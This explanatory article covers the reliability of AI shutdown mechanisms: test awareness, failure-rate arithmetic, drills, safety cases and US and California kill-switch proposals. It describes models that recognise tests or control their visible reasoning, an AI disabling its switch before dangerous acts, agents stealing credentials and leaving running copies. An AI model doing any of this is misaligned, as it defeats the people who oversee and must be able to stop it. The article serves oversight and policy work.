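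One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary use. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each of their recordings was to come from an evaluation. The software-bug and command-line tasks scored above 0.9 even before the stop order. The real developers' sessions scored 0.43 without the order and 0.79 with it, so the order seems to make a session look like a test. However, the same two models gave an average of 0.81 to a separate set of transcripts from genuine use, which suggests that they couldn't easily tell these tests from real work, though the models under test might be better at it.

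Testers can also leave out the runs in which a model shows signs of suspicion. When OpenAI did this with its replayed staff tasks, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this method excludes only runs in which the model writes down its suspicion, and Astra has unusual control over what it writes. In tests where users told models how to reason, such as by avoiding certain words, Astra followed the instruction in 61 per cent of medium-length cases, compared with 16 per cent for Sol. When Astra was asked a history question and told to think about something else, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

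## Failure rates, drills and outside checks

A stop from outside doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but it can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a relay whose contacts have stuck together. Feldgoise and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI kill switches the emergency systems that refineries and chemical plants use to halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Those systems have the same problem. Engineers estimate how often they will fail and test them on a schedule to keep that number low, without claiming that they will always work.

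### How often a switch is broken when someone needs it

An emergency switch is rarely used, so if it breaks, people may not notice until they need it. Engineers call this an *undetected dangerous failure*. (If a fault trips the switch instead, people notice at once because the plant stops.) The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the switch doesn't work when somebody uses it. To keep this probability low, staff run *proof tests* to find hidden faults so that they can be repaired.

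Suppose hidden faults arise at a steady rate of λ per hour and staff test the switch every T hours. Right after a test, the switch works. Right before the next one, the chance that it has broken is about λT. The average over the whole interval is half of that:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

For a switch with 2 such failures per million hours and one test a year, this is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.009, so roughly one stop order in 114 would fail. With a test every month (730 hours), the figure falls to about 0.0007, or one order in 1,400. The formula is accurate when λT is small, each test finds every fault and staff repair faults immediately.

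IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that people need no more than once a year, the levels correspond to these probabilities:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

With yearly tests, the switch falls near the weak end of level 2. Testing the same switch monthly moves it into the range for level 3. To claim a level, the switch must also meet the standard's requirements for its design and for how engineers develop its software, because the failure rate covers only random hardware faults, such as a worn contact. It doesn't include programming mistakes, which are present in every copy from the first day.

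The result also depends heavily on what the proof test leaves out. Refinery staff sometimes test a shut-off valve by moving it only part of the way, to avoid halting production. That reveals a stuck valve, but not one that leaks when fully closed. Suppose a monthly test finds nine faults in ten, and the rest stay hidden until staff replace the switch after ten years. The hidden tenth alone contributes 0.1 × 0.000002 × 87,600 ÷ 2, or about 0.009, so the switch is slightly worse than one with a complete test every year. A company's monthly test of its AI shutdown has a similar gap if it checks that the main program has ended but never looks for subagents still running.

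### Two switches with the same flaw

An obvious improvement is to add a second switch, so that either one can stop the system. If the two broke independently, the chance of finding both broken would be about (λT)² ÷ 3, or 0.0001 with yearly tests. (That is a little more than 0.009 squared, because both switches are most likely to be broken late in the year.)

But two identical switches may come from the same faulty batch, run the same software or suffer from the same technician's mistake. Engineers call these *common-cause failures*. If one failure in ten strikes both switches at once, the sum has two parts:

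- both break separately: (0.9λT)² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00008
- one cause breaks both: 0.1λT ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0009

The total is about 0.001, more than 90 per cent of it from the shared cause. A third identical switch would hardly help, since it would reduce only the first part. Using two different kinds of switch would be better. If that halved the share of common-cause failures to one in 20, the total would fall to about 0.0005.

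When several ways of shutting down an AI fail together, the shared cause is often an account or a person. A company may be able to cut an agent's power and its network link, but if the same administrator account controls both, anyone who takes over that account can block both shutdown methods.

### What a thousand clean stops establish

Nobody can look up the rate at which a language model starts to ignore stop orders, so testers have to count. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent upper bound, the tester looks for the value of p that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is

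p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. A thousand clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent. A tester relying on trials alone needs about 3,000 clean runs to support a figure of 0.001, the weak end of level 3, and about 30,000 to support 0.0001. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, which is nearly 0.5 per cent for a thousand runs.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester gives a model ten tasks, interrupts each one 100 times, and the model always stops. If its response to a given task never varies between repeats, the 1,000 interruptions count as only ten trials. The upper bound is then about 26 per cent, and more repeats of the same tasks won't lower it.

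### When the system can respond to the test

Both calculations assume that the failure is unrelated to the emergency. This is true of a relay, which is no more likely to stick when somebody is about to need it. It may not be true of an AI, because one that is about to do something its operators would stop may also have a reason to disable the switch.

Suppose an AI disables its shutdown switch before half of its dangerous actions and at no other time. Staff who test the switch every month will nearly always find it intact, and they will calculate a failure probability of 0.0007. In a real emergency, the probability is about one half. Testing every week would lower the calculated figure without making the switch any more likely to work in an emergency.

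The calculation for two switches fails in the same way. It assumes that one failure in ten affects both, a figure that comes from experience with hardware faults, which aren't deliberate. An AI that steals credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, might disable every switch that depends on them. The share of common-cause failures would then be closer to 100 per cent than to 10 per cent, and at 100 per cent the second switch adds no protection.

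The rule of three bounds the failure rate only under test conditions, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Tests can also be too short. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026, which argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and calls for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A tester who issues a stop order in the first minute of a session may learn little about how an agent would respond after six hours, when it has nearly finished its task.

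In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warns that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If a model ignores stop orders in a test and its developers train it on that test until it passes, they can't treat the pass as fresh evidence and need other tests that they have never used in training.

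The thousand clean runs are evidence only about the version that the testers ran. A company that releases a new model every month has to start the count again each time, unless it can show that the change doesn't affect how the model responds to a stop. Even without a new model, a new tool may let an agent schedule work that continues after the stop. Test results for a power relay, by contrast, stay valid through model updates as long as the model can't reach the relay, which is a good practical reason to keep the switch separate from the AI.

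### What a drill should measure

Pressing the button tests only the button. A full drill starts with staged misbehaviour that staff have to notice and ends when people have their service back or can manage without it. The organisers could record five things:

| Measure | What they record |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first misbehaviour until somebody reads an alert about it |
| Time to decide | From the alert until somebody orders a stop |
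| Time to halt | From the order until the last action by the agent or anything it started |
| Copies missed | What is still running when staff report that everything has stopped |
| Effects remaining | Unfinished payments, new accounts, scheduled jobs and services that people have lost |

OpenAI learned in a real emergency that its responders had acted slowly on an alert and had missed a version of the model. A drill could have revealed such problems without an attack on another company.

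Recording the detection, decision and halt times separately helps a company decide what to improve. Suppose a payment agent makes a faulty transfer every ten seconds, and staff take 40 minutes to detect the problem, 25 to decide what to do and 5 to halt the agent. The agent makes 420 faulty transfers in those 70 minutes. Halving the time to halt would prevent 15 of them, while halving the time to detect would prevent 120.

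A drill measures detection fairly only if the staff on call don't know when it will happen, because anyone who knows will be watching the dashboard. But if surprise drills greatly outnumber real incidents, staff may assume that a real alert is another drill and respond slowly. They should therefore have to complete the stop before they learn whether the alert was real.

Missed copies are the hardest to count because the responders don't know about them. The organisers can estimate the number by planting harmless agents. Say they hide 20 around the network, and the responders find 18 of them along with 45 other agents. If the planted agents are as easy to find as the rest, the responders also found about 90 per cent of the others, so there were about 50 and about five are still running. The estimate is too low if the real agents are harder to find than the planted ones, so the organisers should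 try hard to hide at least a few.

Companies can practise detecting incidents without shutting anything down. Business Standard reports that OpenAI, in an October 2026 publication, described testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable those systems. The recordings are biased because they include only incidents that somebody noticed. Simulated attempts help fill that gap if their designers think of attacks that haven't happened yet.

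A drill on part of a system is less disruptive than a drill on all of it, but it may leave out the part that fails. For example, staff who switch off one data centre learn whether its machines stop, but not whether they can stop a service that moves its work to another data centre when the first one shuts down.

For a plant's emergency shutdown, engineers combine the failure probabilities of the sensor, the controller and the valve, because all three have to work. The same can be done for an AI, with invented numbers here. Suppose the monitor misses 10 per cent of dangerous incidents, the staff wrongly decide against a stop in 10 per cent of those they hear about, the switch fails in 0.9 per cent of attempts and a copy survives in 5 per cent of the stops that otherwise work. If these chances are independent, the whole mechanism succeeds with probability

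0.9 × 0.9 × 0.991 × 0.95 ≈ 0.76

The shutdown process as a whole fails in about 24 per cent of incidents. Testing the switch every month instead of every year reduces that to 23 per cent. A company could spend heavily on a level 3 switch and be hardly any safer, because the people and the search for copies fail much more often than the switch does.

### Combining tests with proofs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts from one claim, such as "staff can halt this agent within ten minutes", and breaks it into smaller claims until each is small enough for somebody to prove or test. For an agent behind Carey's shutdown module, part of it might look like this:

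| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| After reading a stop signal, the module passes on no more commands | Proof from the module's four-row table |
| The real device behaves as the table says | Verification of the code, tests with power cuts |
| The signal reaches the module | Failure rates and proof tests |
| The agent can't act except through the module | A review of accounts and networks, and outside testers who try to get round it |
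| Somebody sends the signal in time | Surprise drills |
| The stop leaves nothing dangerous behind | Drills in which people take over the work |

The proof supports only the first row. It is still useful, because no number of trials could cover every command an agent might send. But each of its assumptions is a claim that needs its own evidence, and the argument is only as strong as the weakest of these claims.

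No number of clean runs can prove the perfect obedience that Carey and Everitt's theorem requires, but a designer can sometimes compensate by limiting the harm. If the bank's own controls prevent an agent from losing more than £5 million, a disobedience rate of 0.3 per cent costs at most £15,000 per stop order on average. The company can then decide whether to accept that loss. If nobody can set an upper limit on the harm, the 0.3 per cent disobedience rate may matter more than everything else in the document.

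The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they can end up looking for reassuring evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. An AI company with a release date has at least as much reason to assume its system is safe, so someone else should be able to challenge the safety case and run the drills.

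### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. It has not become law. In November 2026, Feldgoise and colleagues listed it among recent proposals for mandatory kill switches, alongside Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean. Some of the proposals would require companies to have a kill switch and also let officials order its use.

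According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Lieu and Moran's bill would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, measured at cloud prices, if the company that operates the system offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The company would have to maintain the ability to refuse new requests, block users, cut the system's computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut the model down completely.

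The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after incidents such as an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first require the company to restrict access or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, keep the weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then check by audit, inspection or forensic review. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order.

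Lieu argues for the bill on the grounds that AI companies have no legal duty to maintain a way to shut down their systems, even as those systems begin to make payments or control transport. Moran says that AI should keep advancing, but that people have to keep the ability to control what they build. Both arguments appear in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that several campaign groups support the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

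Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that companies may sometimes need to shut a system down, but that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law to resolve cyber intrusions immediately. He also expects companies to do only what the rules require, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". This second objection applies more strongly to a rule that a company must have a switch than to a rule that it must show, in surprise drills, how fast the switch works and what it misses. Drills also give false assurance if the company knows the tests in advance and trains its models to pass them.

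An emergency government order mainly helps when a company could stop its AI system but won't. It gives someone outside the company the authority to decide, which matters if a shutdown would be expensive. But the order still relies on the company's own switch. If an AI has already sabotaged that switch, a government order won't work any better than the company's own.

As Anadolu describes the bill, its conditions on coverage might also exclude a model that only the developer's staff have used, since outside users can't reach it and it earns nothing. The July attack involved a pre-release model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Coverage may depend largely on whether the final wording treats an unreleased version as part of the product that the company already sells.

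### California's order

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that combines the idea of a kill switch with independent checks. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order didn't require any company to install a switch. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly and completely.

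The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* reports that Newsom acknowledged that "kill switch" means different things to different people. He wanted the experts to define the term. One proposal under the order was for an independent organisation to verify "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Repeated checks would partly address the problem that models change after testing. Jason Goldman, one of the four experts, says in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) that whether a model can be reliably shut down is one of the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

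The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes letting the state halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance, so each real shutdown would also serve as a test.

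According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies would prepare plans with their cloud providers for ending training runs, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent bodies would test these plans periodically, checking whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These tests would be much closer to a full drill than to a check that a shutdown button works. The article also acknowledges that it is hard to disable models already running on independent servers elsewhere, a problem that testing at the developer's offices will not fix.

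Outside checks are useful only if the checkers can report a failure without risking future work. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies because they want to keep working with them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report's answers include state licences that auditors could lose if they aren't independent enough. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Assignment seems more important, since under licensing alone companies could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor.

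None of this is law yet. In late November, Newsom asked legislators to pass the proposals within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any bills passed. In *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), CalMatters expects that the decision to call a special session to pass them quickly would more likely fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.
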